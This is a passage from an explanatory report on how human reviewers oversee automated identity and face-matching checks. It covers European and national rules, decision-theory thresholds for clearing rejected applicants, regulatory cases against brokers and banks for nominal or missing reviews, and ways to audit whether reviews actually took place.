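The text is less consistent about faces. The rule that a disagreement ends the check applies only when a reviewer and the software compare the faces in parallel. ETSI also lets the software go first, with a reviewer stepping in when it finds no reliable match. The same reviewer with the same opinion can clear the woman with the rejected selfie under the second arrangement but not the first. Both arrangements can reach the standard's higher level of assurance. The difference would make sense if "no reliable match" meant only borderline scores, but the text does not define it that way.

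Another exception lets a provider combine elements of the standard in a way it does not describe, as long as the provider demonstrates that it handles the risks properly. In principle, somebody could use this exception to argue for checking photographed cards without a reviewer. The European Commission removed the exception for digital identity wallets. Its wallet rules also require the provider to read the reference photograph from the document's chip, so a photographed card is not enough on its own.

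A second regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025), makes the ETSI standard the reference for issuing qualified certificates, which support legally recognised electronic signatures. It applies from 19 August 2027. Both regulations require a provider's target error rates for fully automated checks to be no higher than its targets for hybrid checks. This prevents a provider from setting higher target error rates when it removes its reviewers. However, the provider sets both targets, so it can allow high error rates in automated checks if it allows the same rates in hybrid checks.

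ETSI is preparing a full European standard to succeed the current specification. Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461*, a guide from a company that sells identity software, describes the July 2026 version as a draft that may still change, so nobody can yet rely on the draft's rules about reviewers. Both regulations cite the 2025 specification by number, so a new standard would not replace it in these laws until the Commission amended them.

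National rules deal with disagreement in other ways. France's scheme for remote identity providers, PVID, lets an operator overrule the software on a photographed document but not on a failed chip. In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin's 2017 circular on video identification relies on a trained employee to conduct the call. The employee must end the call if poor light or a bad picture prevents a proper check.

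India's central bank allows banks to identify customers through a video call with a trained bank official, under its video-based customer identification process (V-CIP). The account becomes operational only after a concurrent audit of the approval. NIST's record rule requires reasons when a referee refuses someone, whereas the Indian rule adds scrutiny to acceptances. The audit could catch a careless or corrupt approval before it does any harm, but every genuine customer has to wait for it.

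The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses excludes biometric verification whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. An ordinary comparison between a selfie and a passport is therefore not subject to the duty, which applies to high-risk systems, to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. The exclusion does not clearly cover a search for duplicate accounts, which compares one face with many. The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

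### How sure a reviewer should be

None of these rules gives a reviewer a number to work with, but decision theory can. Let *P* be the probability that a rejected applicant is genuine, *Ca* the cost of wrongly accepting an impostor and *Cr* the cost of wrongly refusing a genuine person. Clearing the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − *P*, and refusing them is a mistake with probability *P*. The expected costs are:

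Cost of clearing = (1 − *P*) × *Ca*

Cost of refusing = *P* × *Cr*

The reviewer should clear the applicant when clearing costs less. Rearranging gives:

Clear if *P* > *Ca* ÷ (*Ca* + *Cr*)

If accepting an impostor costs 20 times as much as refusing a genuine person, the threshold is 20 ÷ 21, or 95.2 percent. The fallback queue in the earlier example was only 91 percent genuine, so the reviewer needs further evidence before clearing anyone in it.

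The queue held 999 genuine people and 100 impostors, so the odds that any one of them was genuine were about 10 to 1. The threshold of 95.2 percent equals odds of 20 to 1. To reach that threshold, the reviewer needs evidence that doubles the odds, which means something at least twice as likely to appear when the applicant is genuine as when they are an impostor. The table repeats the calculation for other costs.

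| Cost of a wrongful acceptance, if a wrongful refusal costs 1 | Applicant must be genuine with a probability above | Evidence must multiply the queue's odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 2 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 10 |

A multiplier below 1 means that the reviewer should clear people unless something counts against them.

A reviewer's comparison of the two faces can be strong enough evidence to decide a case. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw a "different" label still answered "same" for 66 percent of same-person pairs and 17 percent of different-person pairs. If one of them answered "same", the odds that the applicant is genuine would rise by a factor of 66 ÷ 17, or about 3.9, from 10 to 1 to about 39 to 1. If they answered "different", the odds would fall to about 4 to 1. The applicant would still probably be genuine, but the reviewer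 should refuse them because admitting an impostor does so much harm.

On the same figures, such a reviewer is worth having only if a wrongful acceptance costs between about four and about 39 times as much as a wrongful refusal. Below that range, the service would do better to clear everyone, and above it, to refuse everyone. If a wrongful acceptance costs 20 and a wrongful refusal costs 1, the 17 wrongful acceptances and 340 wrongful refusals calculated earlier cost 680 in total, compared with 999 for refusing the whole queue and 2,000 for clearing it. ETSI's rule that a disagreement ends the check therefore makes sense only if accepting an impostor is very costly or reviewers are poor.

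The default can also reverse when the queue includes people whose documents the software wrongly rejected. About 99 percent of the applicants in that queue are genuine, which gives odds of around 109 to 1, already well above 20 to 1. The reviewer should then clear applicants unless the evidence against them, such as lettering in the wrong typeface, is strong enough to cut the odds to less than a fifth of that figure. This assumes that the reviewer knows nothing else about the case. A service that can tell a glare problem from a suspected forgery should use separate odds for each instead of the average, because the odds differ between them.

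Instead of clearing or refusing an applicant, a reviewer can escalate the case to an interview. A perfectly accurate interview would be worth at most the expected harm of the mistake it prevents. In the example, that is 0.8 times the harm of a wrongful refusal if the reviewer was about to refuse the applicant, and 0.5 times if the reviewer was about to clear them. Interviews would therefore do more good for applicants the reviewer was about to refuse. Real interviews are less accurate and so worth less, but the comparison suggests that a service with few referees should not reserve them for checking approvals.

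Setting the costs is the hard part. A bank that refuses a genuine customer loses the profit on one account. Someone who cannot claim unemployment benefit may lose their home, and that loss is not in the provider's accounts. If the provider sets *Cr* from its own losses, reviewers who follow the formula will refuse too many people. A good appeal route reduces the harm of a refusal, since the applicant loses a few days rather than the benefit itself. A provider without such a route should include the full loss in *Cr*.

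### The courier whose selfies did not match

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, lost access to his Uber Eats account in 2021. The app regularly asked couriers for a selfie and compared it with their stored photograph. Identity checks use the same one-to-one comparison, but with the photograph on a document. Uber told him it had found "continued mismatches" between his pictures. He brought a discrimination claim with support from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and a couriers' union. Uber settled in 2024, by which time he was working on the platform again.

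The nature of the human review remains in dispute. Uber said that its process included "robust human review" and that automated face verification was not the reason Manjang had lost access. The Commission said that nobody had given him a clear and effective way to challenge the technology. The case was settled, so no tribunal decided whether a reviewer had properly compared the photographs or whether the software discriminated. The case therefore doesn't establish that a reviewer deferred to the software, but it does show that a refusal can have serious consequences, since Manjang lost a source of income and needed a legal case to contest the decision.

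The override formula can also help a reviewer avoid giving too much weight to "continued mismatches". If the software handles a person's face badly, or the stored photograph is poor, that person will tend to fail every time. A second failed selfie then adds little evidence of an impostor, and a tenth adds almost nothing. A reviewer who counts each failure as new evidence will become too confident that the person is an impostor.

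Differences in error rates between groups have a similar effect. NIST's limit allows a group's false non-match rate to be 25 percent above the population's. In the example, a rejected person from a group at that limit would have odds of about 12.5 to 1 of being genuine, compared with 10 to 1 overall, if impostors were equally common in both. A rejection is weaker evidence of fraud against someone the software often wrongly rejects, so that person should need less additional proof to be cleared. That person would also be the most likely to lose an account under a rule that lets repeated failures close it automatically.

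## How review procedures and audit trails have failed in practice

Nobody outside Uber established whether a reviewer had properly compared Manjang's photographs. Regulators can usually find out more than an applicant because they can demand a company's internal records. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit that regulates US brokerage firms, has published findings on several online brokers. The firms and individuals it sanctioned in the cases below settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has examined them.

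These cases don't show how often reviews fail, because they include only failures that somebody caught. Nobody has counted the brokers that made the same mistakes unnoticed or that handled their warnings well. Most of the cases also involve less evidence than a selfie check, since US brokers can verify a new customer by comparing a name, address, date of birth and Social Security number with databases, without seeing a document or a face. But when software flags a Social Security number, someone at the broker has to decide what happens to the application, just as someone at a bank does when software flags a selfie.

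Automation bias can explain a bad decision only if a person made it, so it matters in each case whether anyone saw the warning. If software opened an account and nobody saw the warning, training reviewers to be more sceptical would not have helped.

### Warnings that triggered no review

The trading app Robinhood approved most of its new customers automatically. Its clearing firm, which executed the customers' trades, also checked new accounts and flagged suspicious details, such as a Social Security number that the government had never issued or an address that belonged to a storage facility. Radical Compliance's *Robinhood, Part II*, a commentary on FINRA's 2021 settlement with the company, reports that Robinhood's software approved 94 percent of the accounts that the clearing firm had flagged for a "high probability" that the Social Security number belonged to someone else. It also reports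 that from June 2016 to November 2018, Robinhood approved more than 90,000 accounts flagged for potential fraud without obtaining any physical identification.

Robinhood's software ignored the warning and opened the accounts. No reviewer had considered the warning and rejected it, so these approvals were not overrides. The company had no rule to keep a flagged account closed until a person cleared it. It had written policies for checking customers, but its software did not follow them.

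Some of the 90,000 customers had probably mistyped a number or shared an address with relatives, and FINRA did not find that all of them were impostors. A reviewer could have asked each customer for a driving licence and approved many of them within days, so putting customers on hold need not have meant refusing them.

SoFi Securities had a similar gap in the checks for its cash management account, SoFi Money. In 2024, FINRA fined the firm $1.1 million for relying from December 2018 to April 2019 on "a largely automated process" that was vulnerable to fictitious and stolen identities, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SoFi Securities Hit With $1.1M FINRA Fine Over Theft in Cash Accounts* (2024). The firm approved about 800 accounts that third parties used to move about $8.6 million out of accounts at other institutions, according to GlobeSt's *SoFi Securities Hit With $1.1M FINRA Fine Over Theft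 in Cash Accounts* (2024), though Finextra's *SoFi fined $1.1 million over flawed ID programme* puts the amount at $8.1 million. ThinkAdvisor gives $2.5 million for the stolen funds, so the thieves may have failed to withdraw most of what they moved.

The victims were other institutions' customers, which made it harder for SoFi to notice the fraud through complaints from its own customers, but SoFi reported the matter to FINRA itself. According to Financial Advisor's *SoFi Settles With Finra*, the company later reviewed thousands of high-risk accounts, and FINRA said all the injured parties had got their money back.

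Finextra quotes FINRA's finding that SoFi opened accounts "without a reasonable review of potential red flags". None of these reports describes a reviewer who saw a red flag and dismissed it. The "largely automated" process may have included some human decisions, so automation bias is possible, but the published findings contain no evidence of it.

FINRA (2026) fined Stash Capital, an online broker, $450,000 in March 2026. Stash's first automated check approved some applications, rejected those where it could not verify the applicant's identity, and called the rest "indeterminate", meaning that the details matched but there was an alert for possible identity theft. Stash then put the rejected and indeterminate applications through further automated checks, which did not address the reason for the first result.

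Those extra checks could do little about identity theft, because someone who has stolen a complete set of details will pass another comparison with a database about as often as the real person would. If thieves submitted one in five of the indeterminate applications, and 95 percent of thieves and real applicants alike passed the second check, one in five of the approved applications would still come from thieves. To tell the two groups apart, the second check has to test something that a thief is less likely to have, such as the victim's licence or face.

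Stash also approved about 350 accounts for applicants who had given only the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, because it wrongly believed that its supplier was verifying complete numbers, according to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Customer Identification and Identity Theft Prevention Program*, which quotes the settlement at length. Orrick's *FINRA fines firm $450K for alleged BSA/AML, customer identification deficiencies* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the approvals from January 2019 to April 2022. A few test applications with incomplete numbers would probably have exposed the mistake much sooner.

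Stash approved another group of customers without further verification, although they had supposedly been born in the 1930s and 1940s and their applications contained other signs of identity fraud. Plenty of people in their eighties open accounts, so a date of birth is weak evidence by itself. A reviewer could have considered it together with the other signs, but Stash's written procedures did not adequately explain when or how it would review customer information manually.

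Stash's clearing firm warned it about suspicious requests to reverse payments from a group of accounts, many of which shared a phone number. About 200 Stash accounts used that number. According to FindKnowDo, Stash did not investigate the number after the warning and let customers open more accounts with that number for almost six months.

Someone at Stash presumably read the notice, whereas Robinhood's approvals were automatic. But the published findings do not describe anyone examining the accounts and concluding that they were genuine. The firm introduced written monitoring procedures in May 2022, but these did not specify who should do the monitoring, how often, or when to escalate a case. An employee who took the warning seriously might still not have known whose job it was to act.

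Stash also gave people a task better suited to software. FINRA found that Stash, which had millions of accounts, relied solely on manual reviews to connect red flags at account opening with later ones. Software can find every account that shares a phone number almost instantly. A person is more useful afterwards, for working out whether the accounts belong to a family, a small business or a fraud ring. The problems arose while the business was growing rapidly, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $450,000 for Alleged BSA/AML Program Deficiencies* (2026).

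The British bank Monzo also grew quickly and had weak checks. In July 2025, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), fined it £21.1 million for failings in its controls against financial crime. Monzo had accepted customers who gave implausible addresses, including Buckingham Palace and 10 Downing Street. Any reviewer who read those applications should have noticed, so probably nobody read them. A false address does not prove that an applicant is an impostor, but the bank should have questioned it.

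In August 2020, the FCA barred Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers, but by June 2022 the bank had signed up more than 34,000 of them. Like Robinhood, Monzo needed a control that stopped such accounts from opening. The FCA's main findings concern the bank's systems and do not show that reviewers saw valid warnings and deferred to software.

Some smaller brokers gave reviewers no instructions for handling a warning. FINRA (2025) fined Redbridge Securities $475,000, partly because its procedures did not explain how to investigate signs of identity theft when a customer opened an account. The firm had also not reasonably assessed the risks of verifying customers who lived in China. Sanctuary Securities had no rule for what to do when it could not form a reasonable belief about a customer's identity.

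FINRA found that Michael Molinaro, the anti-money-laundering officer at Network 1 Financial Securities, knew of red flags across the firm's investment banking business and never investigated any of that activity. It also considered the firm's identity checks inadequate for foreign customers who did not appear in person. FINRA suspended Molinaro from supervisory roles for three months and fined the firm $400,000. The findings do not mention any software that had told him the activity was safe, so his inaction does not appear to have been automation bias.

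### Approvals that nobody could have examined

Robinhood nominally had a person approve new accounts. Radical Compliance reported that the company opened more than 5.5 million accounts in 30 months, that one person approved more than half of them, and that no employee's main job was customer identification. The law firm Faegre Drinker's analysis, *Robinhood $70 Million FINRA Penalty*, identifies this person as a principal, the term for a licensed supervisor at a US brokerage.

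Radical Compliance calculated that the principal would have had to approve 2.1 accounts a minute, day and night, to approve half of the 5.5 million accounts in thirty months. Someone working 40 hours a week without a holiday would have had just under seven seconds per account. By comparison, former ID.me employees described a target of 20 to 30 seconds per document.

Reviewing every account would have taken a large team, but reviewing only the flagged accounts would not have. The table uses two review times per file, 80 seconds (the average ID.me gave for its document reviewers) and a more generous 10 minutes. It assumes 40-hour weeks over the same 30 months.

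| Files to review | Time per file | Total hours | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5.5 million accounts | 80 seconds | 122,000 | 23.5 |
| The 90,000 flagged accounts | 80 seconds | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| The 90,000 flagged accounts | 10 minutes | 15,000 | 2.9 |

Robinhood had one principal approving millions of accounts, most of which nobody had reason to doubt, while its software opened the flagged ones. Three people could have spent 10 minutes on each flagged account, so the company would have needed little extra staff to review only those accounts and could have kept its automatic approvals for everyone else.

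The principal's approvals were nominal reviews, because nobody could have examined an application properly at that speed. Training the principal to distrust the software would therefore have changed nothing. The approvals are not clear evidence of automation bias, even though a person appears to have endorsed whatever the software produced, because the records would have looked the same however much the principal trusted it.

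Robinhood had people check some of its automated approvals for options trading, a riskier kind of investment for which customers had to qualify. FINRA found that the company's "option account approval bots" often approved customers based on inconsistent or illogical information, with only limited oversight by principals. According to Faegre Drinker, human reviewers looked at 20 applications a week for years, and later at 500. They checked only whether the bots had worked correctly, not whether the applicants should have qualified.

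A weekly sample of 20 approvals is too small to catch many errors. If one approval in 100 were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no wrong approvals in 82 percent of weeks. A sample of 500 would almost always contain at least one. But a larger sample would not help if the reviewer checks only that the software followed its rules, because that reviewer will accept every bad decision the rules produce. In an identity check, the equivalent would be confirming that a selfie scored above the threshold without looking at the face.

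Robinhood's identity checks were still inadequate in the next period FINRA examined. From November 2018 to August 2020, the company approved about 14 million new accounts using an automated process that sometimes let them through despite signs of identity fraud, according to *Robinhood Fine*, a summary by SteelEye, which sells compliance software. That is more than 600,000 accounts a month, over three times the earlier pace. FINRA's 2025 settlement, which included a $26 million fine, covered this period along with many unrelated failings. The second period ended before FINRA announced the 2021 settlement, so Robinhood had not ignored that settlement.

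Robinhood later reviewed accounts it had already opened and found that about 2 million of the 14 million, or 14 percent, needed further review. It closed more than 100,000 because it could not verify the customers' identities, about 5 percent of the accounts that needed further review and 0.7 percent of the total. In its announcement, FINRA said only that the company had opened "thousands of accounts" without reasonably verifying the customer.

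The lookback shows that a very large number of accounts had unresolved questions after the company had approved them. The 100,000 closures do not measure how many impostors got in, or how well people would have judged these cases when they first arose. Some closed accounts may have belonged to genuine customers who ignored a request for documents, and some impostors with convincing stolen details may have kept theirs. At 80 seconds each, reviewing 2 million files would take about 44,000 hours, or a year's work for 21 people. Reviewing them at account opening would have taken no longer, and it would have happened before the customers could use the accounts.

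Monitoring after account opening was a second chance to catch impostors, but Robinhood had too few people for it. SteelEye reports that in January 2020, when customers were making nearly a million trades a day, two full-time analysts and one supervisor handled the trade surveillance alerts. At times that year, staff took about six months on average to finish reviewing a suspicious case after it was escalated. They reviewed some alerts only partially or not at all. The company identified a case management system as critical in 2019 but did not introduce one until late 2021. Staff had earlier temporarily stopped producing one surveillance report because the file was too large to open.

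No person overrode the warning in the automated approvals, and a hold would have prevented that failure. People were available to handle the monitoring backlog, but an escalated case could wait for months. Reducing that wait required more analysts or fewer false alarms.

Reviews can be nominal for reasons other than a shortage of time. In March 2026, FINRA suspended a supervisor, Lester Hochler, from supervisory roles for one month. Two of his firm's representatives had each recommended risky products to four retail customers. One representative had sent him application documents listing the customer's age, risk tolerance and objectives. FINRA found that Hochler approved the recommendations without taking any steps to confirm that they had a reasonable basis. The case concerned investment advice, and the findings mention neither an automated recommendation nor a heavy workload. A company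 that gives its reviewers enough time therefore still has to check whether they use that time to review.

### Missing and false records

Sanctuary Securities, the broker with no rule for unverified customers, received reports of unusual transactions from its clearing firm. FINRA found that Sanctuary cleared many of them "without a reasonably documented evaluation" of whether they were suspicious, and attributed this to a lack of written guidance. Some employees may have reviewed the transactions carefully without recording their work, while others may not have reviewed them at all. Without a record, neither a regulator nor a manager trying to decide who needs training can tell which employees did the review.

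At United First Partners, another broker, Elizabeth Dickerson was supposed to review statements from employees' outside trading accounts, but she kept no record of which accounts she had reviewed each month. For about a year during the Covid-19 pandemic, she reviewed none, because the statements went to an office where she was not working. FINRA found that the firm and Dickerson failed to detect three employees' trading in shares that the firm's researchers covered. A monthly list of completed reviews would have revealed the lapse if someone else had read it.

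Canaccord Genuity, a larger broker, had such a record. Its electronic platforms logged whether and when employees had reviewed most of its daily trade surveillance reports, which covered matters such as market manipulation. According to FINRA, neither the head of the compliance group nor the anti-money-laundering officer looked at these readily accessible logs for over four years. Between October 2016 and May 2022, more than three-quarters of the reports went unread for a year or longer, more than a quarter for three years or longer, and some for over five.

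The low number of escalations should also have prompted questions. The group that read the surveillance reports escalated two instances of potentially suspicious trading in 2017, one in 2018, four in 2019 and 13 in 2020, although the firm handled a large volume of high-risk trades. Most of the reports had gone unread, so the low number was not good evidence that almost every trade was innocent.

When FINRA then asked Canaccord for evidence of the reviews, a compliance officer falsified documents to make it appear that she and her colleagues had completed reviews that they had not done. The firm had already learned that she was putting a supervisor's electronic signature on regulatory filings and making certifications that she knew to be false, but it did not supervise her more closely or remove her responsibility for answering regulators' requests. In March 2026, Canaccord agreed to pay $20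 million for these and many other failings.

At Canaccord, nobody independent compared the platform's log with the work the group was supposed to do, and the person who answered questions about the reviews was one of the people responsible for doing them. An identity service could make the same mistake if its review manager prepared the evidence for the auditor. ETSI's tamper-proof record would help only if the auditor received the original log rather than a later summary.

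In the Canaccord case, the surveillance software produced warnings for people to examine, and most of the time nobody examined them. Automation bias does not explain this failure either. These were not errors of omission in Skitka's sense, because the software had issued warnings.

### Staff who supply or encourage false information

An employee who helps an applicant give false information can defeat a review that works as intended. In February 2025, the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange OKX pleaded guilty in a New York federal court to operating an unlicensed money transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million. OKX officially barred customers in the United States, but according to the Department of Justice, an employee encouraged a prospective US customer to submit false identity information to open an account.

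The OKX employee knew the truth and helped the applicant hide it, so more careful face comparison or a lower quota would not have solved the problem. The company needed to monitor what employees told applicants and check the stated nationality against evidence that the applicant could not simply type in. Assigning cases to reviewers at random would not have helped, because the advice came before the application reached a reviewer. The plea concerned the company's licence and its American business as a whole, so the size of the penalty does not measure the harm from that employee's advice.

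Employees can also fake a customer's consent. FINRA barred Avinesh Shankar from the industry in March 2026 after finding that he had forged customers' signatures on applications for annuities, contracts that pay a regular income. The customers did not know about the applications. His firm paid him $511,609.74 in advance commissions on annuities that nobody funded. The customers were apparently real people, so a reviewer who checked only that they existed would have found nothing wrong.

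Shankar's firm paid commissions before anyone had funded the annuities, which gave him a reason to submit false applications. The firm could have reduced that incentive by paying later or by having another employee contact each customer first. The notices that NIST requires after a successful identity check can also expose a fraud, even when the file looks complete and correct.

Signatures in an audit trail can be false even when the transactions are genuine. FINRA (2025) suspended Kayla Holeman, a broker's representative, for 45 days because she had forged four customers' electronic signatures, one of them on a form for opening a securities account. The customers had authorised the transactions and none of them complained, but an auditor who relied on the forms would have wrongly concluded that the customers had signed them.

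## How to tell from the records whether a review took place

The forms that Holeman signed could mislead an auditor because the signatures were false, but a log can mislead even when every entry is accurate. If a reviewer opens a file, waits a minute without looking at it and clicks "approve", the log will correctly show the reviewer's name, how long the file was open and the approval. A more detailed log makes this harder to hide, but an auditor usually also needs to know how the reviewer handled cases the software got wrong.

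### What an audit trail should hold

To reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs to know what the reviewer saw, what they concluded and in what order.

| Entry | What it can reveal | How a nominal review can still fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence displayed | Whether the reviewer could have seen the problem | The images were on the screen, but nobody looked at them |
| Automated result, and when it appeared | Whether the reviewer knew the software's answer before judging | The reviewer copied the answer |
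| First judgement | Whether the software changed the reviewer's mind | The reviewer entered "match" every time |
| Final judgement | Which way any override went | Careful and careless reviewers mostly reach the same result |
| Time spent | Whether the decision was impossibly fast | The reviewer left the file open |
| Reason | Which feature of the evidence decided the case | The reviewer picked a stock phrase from a menu |
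| Reviewer's identity | Workload, training and possible collusion | The named person clicked without reading |
| Later changes | Whether someone altered the record afterwards | Nobody altered it, because the original entry was already empty of content |

The order of events matters most when the reviewer and the software agree. If the reviewer answered "match" before the software's result appeared, the agreement is some evidence of two separate examinations. If the result was on the screen from the start, a reviewer who merely copied it would have left the same entries as one who examined the evidence.

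NIST requires the record of a trusted referee's session to list the evidence the applicant presented, but not the time spent, the referee's first judgement or when the software's answer appeared. The evidence presented may differ from what the referee saw. For example, an applicant might upload both sides of a licence while the referee's screen shows only the front, and it would then be unfair to blame the referee for missing a mismatch on the back.

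Each log record should also include the software version. Without it, an auditor who sees overrides fall by half cannot tell whether the software improved or the reviewers stopped checking its results. NIST expects providers to have a policy for telling client organisations when they change a biometric algorithm.

Privacy rules limit how long providers can keep these records. NIST requires providers to set a retention period for biometric data, and recommends that they delete it when a user asks. A service that deletes selfies after 90 days could not compare the faces again if a victim of impersonation came forward in the fourth month. It would still have the score and the reviewer's notes, which show what the reviewer decided but not whether the faces plainly differed.

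### Why agreement with the software proves little

A reviewer who agrees with the software 99.9 percent of the time may still be checking each case carefully, because a careful reviewer will almost always agree with an accurate system. In the earlier example of a hybrid check with forged documents, the software accepted roughly 89,000 applicants, 10 of whom were impostors. A perfect reviewer would agree with the software on 99.99 percent of those cases, and one who never opened a file would agree on 100 percent.

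Let *p* again be the share of cases the software decides correctly, and *c* and *w* the shares of its wrong and right decisions that the reviewer overturns. Then:

Agreement = *p* × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)

Here are three hypothetical reviewers working with software that is right 99 percent of the time.

| Reviewer | Wrong results overturned (*c*) | Right results overturned (*w*) | Agreement |
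|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Careful | 80% | 0.5% | 98.7% |
| Erratic | 10% | 1.2% | 98.7% |

The careful reviewer catches eight times as many of the software's errors as the erratic one, but their agreement rates are the same. The software makes so few errors that catching all of them would lower a reviewer's agreement rate by only one percentage point. Most of the variation in agreement rates between reviewers therefore comes from *w*, the correct results they wrongly override.

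For the same reason, a minimum override rate would be a bad target. A reviewer could meet it by refusing genuine applicants at random. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar risk that the AI Act's concern with automation bias may encourage companies to design systems that people overrule too often. The extra errors would harm the deployer and the people whose cases the reviewers decide.

In a fallback queue, the suspicious pattern is instead a reviewer who overrides the software in every case. In the earlier example, 91 percent of the queue was genuine, so a perfect reviewer would override the software 91 percent of the time. A reviewer who cleared everyone without reading the files would override it every time, and might look independent. An unusual rate, such as Robinhood's approval of 94 percent of certain flagged accounts, is a good reason for an auditor to open the files, but the rate alone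 does not show what is in them.

### Testing reviewers with known answers

Careful reviewers agree with the software less often when it is wrong than nominal reviewers do. To measure this, a service can place test cases whose correct answers it already knows among a reviewer's ordinary work. For a hybrid check, a useful test is an impostor's file that carries the software's label "match". The service also needs test cases with genuine applicants, some of them wrongly labelled "no match", because a reviewer who refused everyone would catch every impostor.

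A scheduled test, such as NIST's yearly one, mainly shows what people can do when they know they are being tested. Seeded cases can show how they perform during routine work with a quota to meet, provided they cannot recognise the tests. NIST also recommends, but does not require, periodic independent tests of fraud controls, including exercises in which a team plays the attacker.

A perfect score on a few cases is weak evidence. Let *m* be the share of impostors that a reviewer misses in the long run. The chance of catching all of *n* seeded impostors is (1 − *m*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 percent upper bound on *m* is the value at which a perfect score would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

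(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = −3.0. When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so:

Upper bound on *m* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Seeded impostors, none missed | Approximate bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

If a reviewer catches all 30 impostors planted as test cases, that shows only that the reviewer's miss rate is probably below about 10 percent. If the reviewer misses one of the 30, that upper limit rises to about 15 percent. At ID.me's stated average pace, a reviewer handles about 340 documents a shift. If one in 100 were a planted impostor, the reviewer would see 30 of them in about nine shifts, but 300 would take roughly four months of working days.

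Testing many reviewers will also produce some perfect scores by luck. A reviewer who misses 10 percent of impostors has about a 4 percent chance of catching all 30, so in a team of 50 such reviewers, about two would probably do so. A manager would be wrong to hold them up as examples to the rest, because they miss impostors at the same rate as everyone else on the team.

Pooling the reviewers' results gives a much tighter bound, but only on the team's average miss rate. If 50 reviewers each judged 30 seeded impostors and the team missed 2 percent of the 1,500 cases, all 30 misses could come from one reviewer who never opened a file.

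The calculation assumes that seeded impostors resemble real ones, but a service can't guarantee this because it can build tests only from the kinds of forgery it knows about. Seeding one case in 100 also makes impostors far more common than one in 8,900, and the face-matching experiments found that people miss more impostors when impostors are rare. The miss rate from seeded cases is therefore probably too low, although it can still reveal that a reviewer is not looking at all.

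### What confirmed fraud, timing and samples can add

Some real impostors may be discovered later, when a victim responds to the notice sent after a successful check or an agency investigates a false claim. NIST recommends that organisations relying on an identity service report the outcomes of their fraud investigations to the service, including those that found no fraud. The service can then look up which reviewer approved each confirmed impostor and what the reviewer saw.

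Approved applicants who later prove to be impostors can reveal attacks that nobody thought to include in seeded tests. The service can count these known misses, but it can't calculate a miss rate because it does not know how many of the people a reviewer refused were impostors or how many approved impostors remain undiscovered. It can still compare reviewers if it assigns cases at random. If nine reviewers with equal caseloads had each approved about three people who later proved to be impostors, and a tenth had approved 12, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

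Decision times are more useful for ruling out a review than for confirming one. Nobody can examine a document in one second, but a reviewer who took three minutes may have spent two of them answering a message. Whether a time in between is long enough depends on the task. Hua and colleagues reported that five seconds is normal for comparing two faces, but it is far too short for checking three security features on a card. It may help to compare a reviewer's times on easy and hard files, since someone who reads them should usually need longer for a blurred licence than for a clear one. Once staff learn that managers monitor decision times, though, they can slow down without checking more carefully.

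A second reviewer can also re-examine a random sample of approved cases. This is a good way to find common faults, such as missing reasons, but a poor way to find rare impostors. If one accepted applicant in 8,900 is an impostor, a sample of 1,000 has only about an 11 percent chance of including one. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a sample would need about 26,700 files for a 95 percent chance, and reviewing them at 80 seconds each would take nearly 600 hours. The second reviewer might still miss the impostor, especially if the file shows a colleague's approval.

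If the service chose files with risk signals, such as a shared phone number, it would find more impostors for the same work. To estimate how many there are among all approved applicants, it would also need to sample files without those signals.

### Automation bias in a single decision

An applicant or a victim of fraud usually cares about one decision, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision can rarely show automation bias, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many data points. If a reviewer accepted an impostor whom the software had marked as a match, the reviewer may have deferred to the software, or may have looked carefully and found the likeness convincing.

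In an experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers wrongly accepted 25 percent of different-person pairs labelled "same" and 17 percent of those labelled "different". If the "same" label never made anyone less likely to accept a pair, then about a third of the wrong acceptances under that label (8 of every 25) would not have happened under the "different" label, but the individual answers don't show which ones.

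Laux and Ruschemeier consider several ways to prove automation bias in a legal dispute. A company could rerun its review process as an experiment, but they expect this to be too slow and expensive in most cases. Standardised tests of automation bias might one day be cheaper, but they warn that psychologists still debate how well a similar test for unconscious prejudice, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour. They conclude that expert testimony is the only workable method for now. A psychologist could examine the records of how the reviews were done, including the warnings that reviewers received about automation bias and the time stamps on their decisions. This could show that the conditions made deference likely, but not that deference caused a particular mistake.

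They also point out that nobody can call a decision biased without knowing the right decision. Their example is hiring software, where the supplier and the employer may disagree about what counts as fair. An identity check does have a right answer, because the applicant either is or is not the document's holder, but the service may never learn that answer for a live case.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it "almost impossible" to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision. They also cite a ruling by the EU's highest court on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court asked whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated one, even if a person could have decided otherwise, and a reviewer's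 name on the file would not be enough to establish that.

### The Uber drivers in Amsterdam

In a case decided on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to judge whether human review was real. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decisions. The case did not involve identity checks. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber replied that its software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of its risk team then decided. The team's protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's information.

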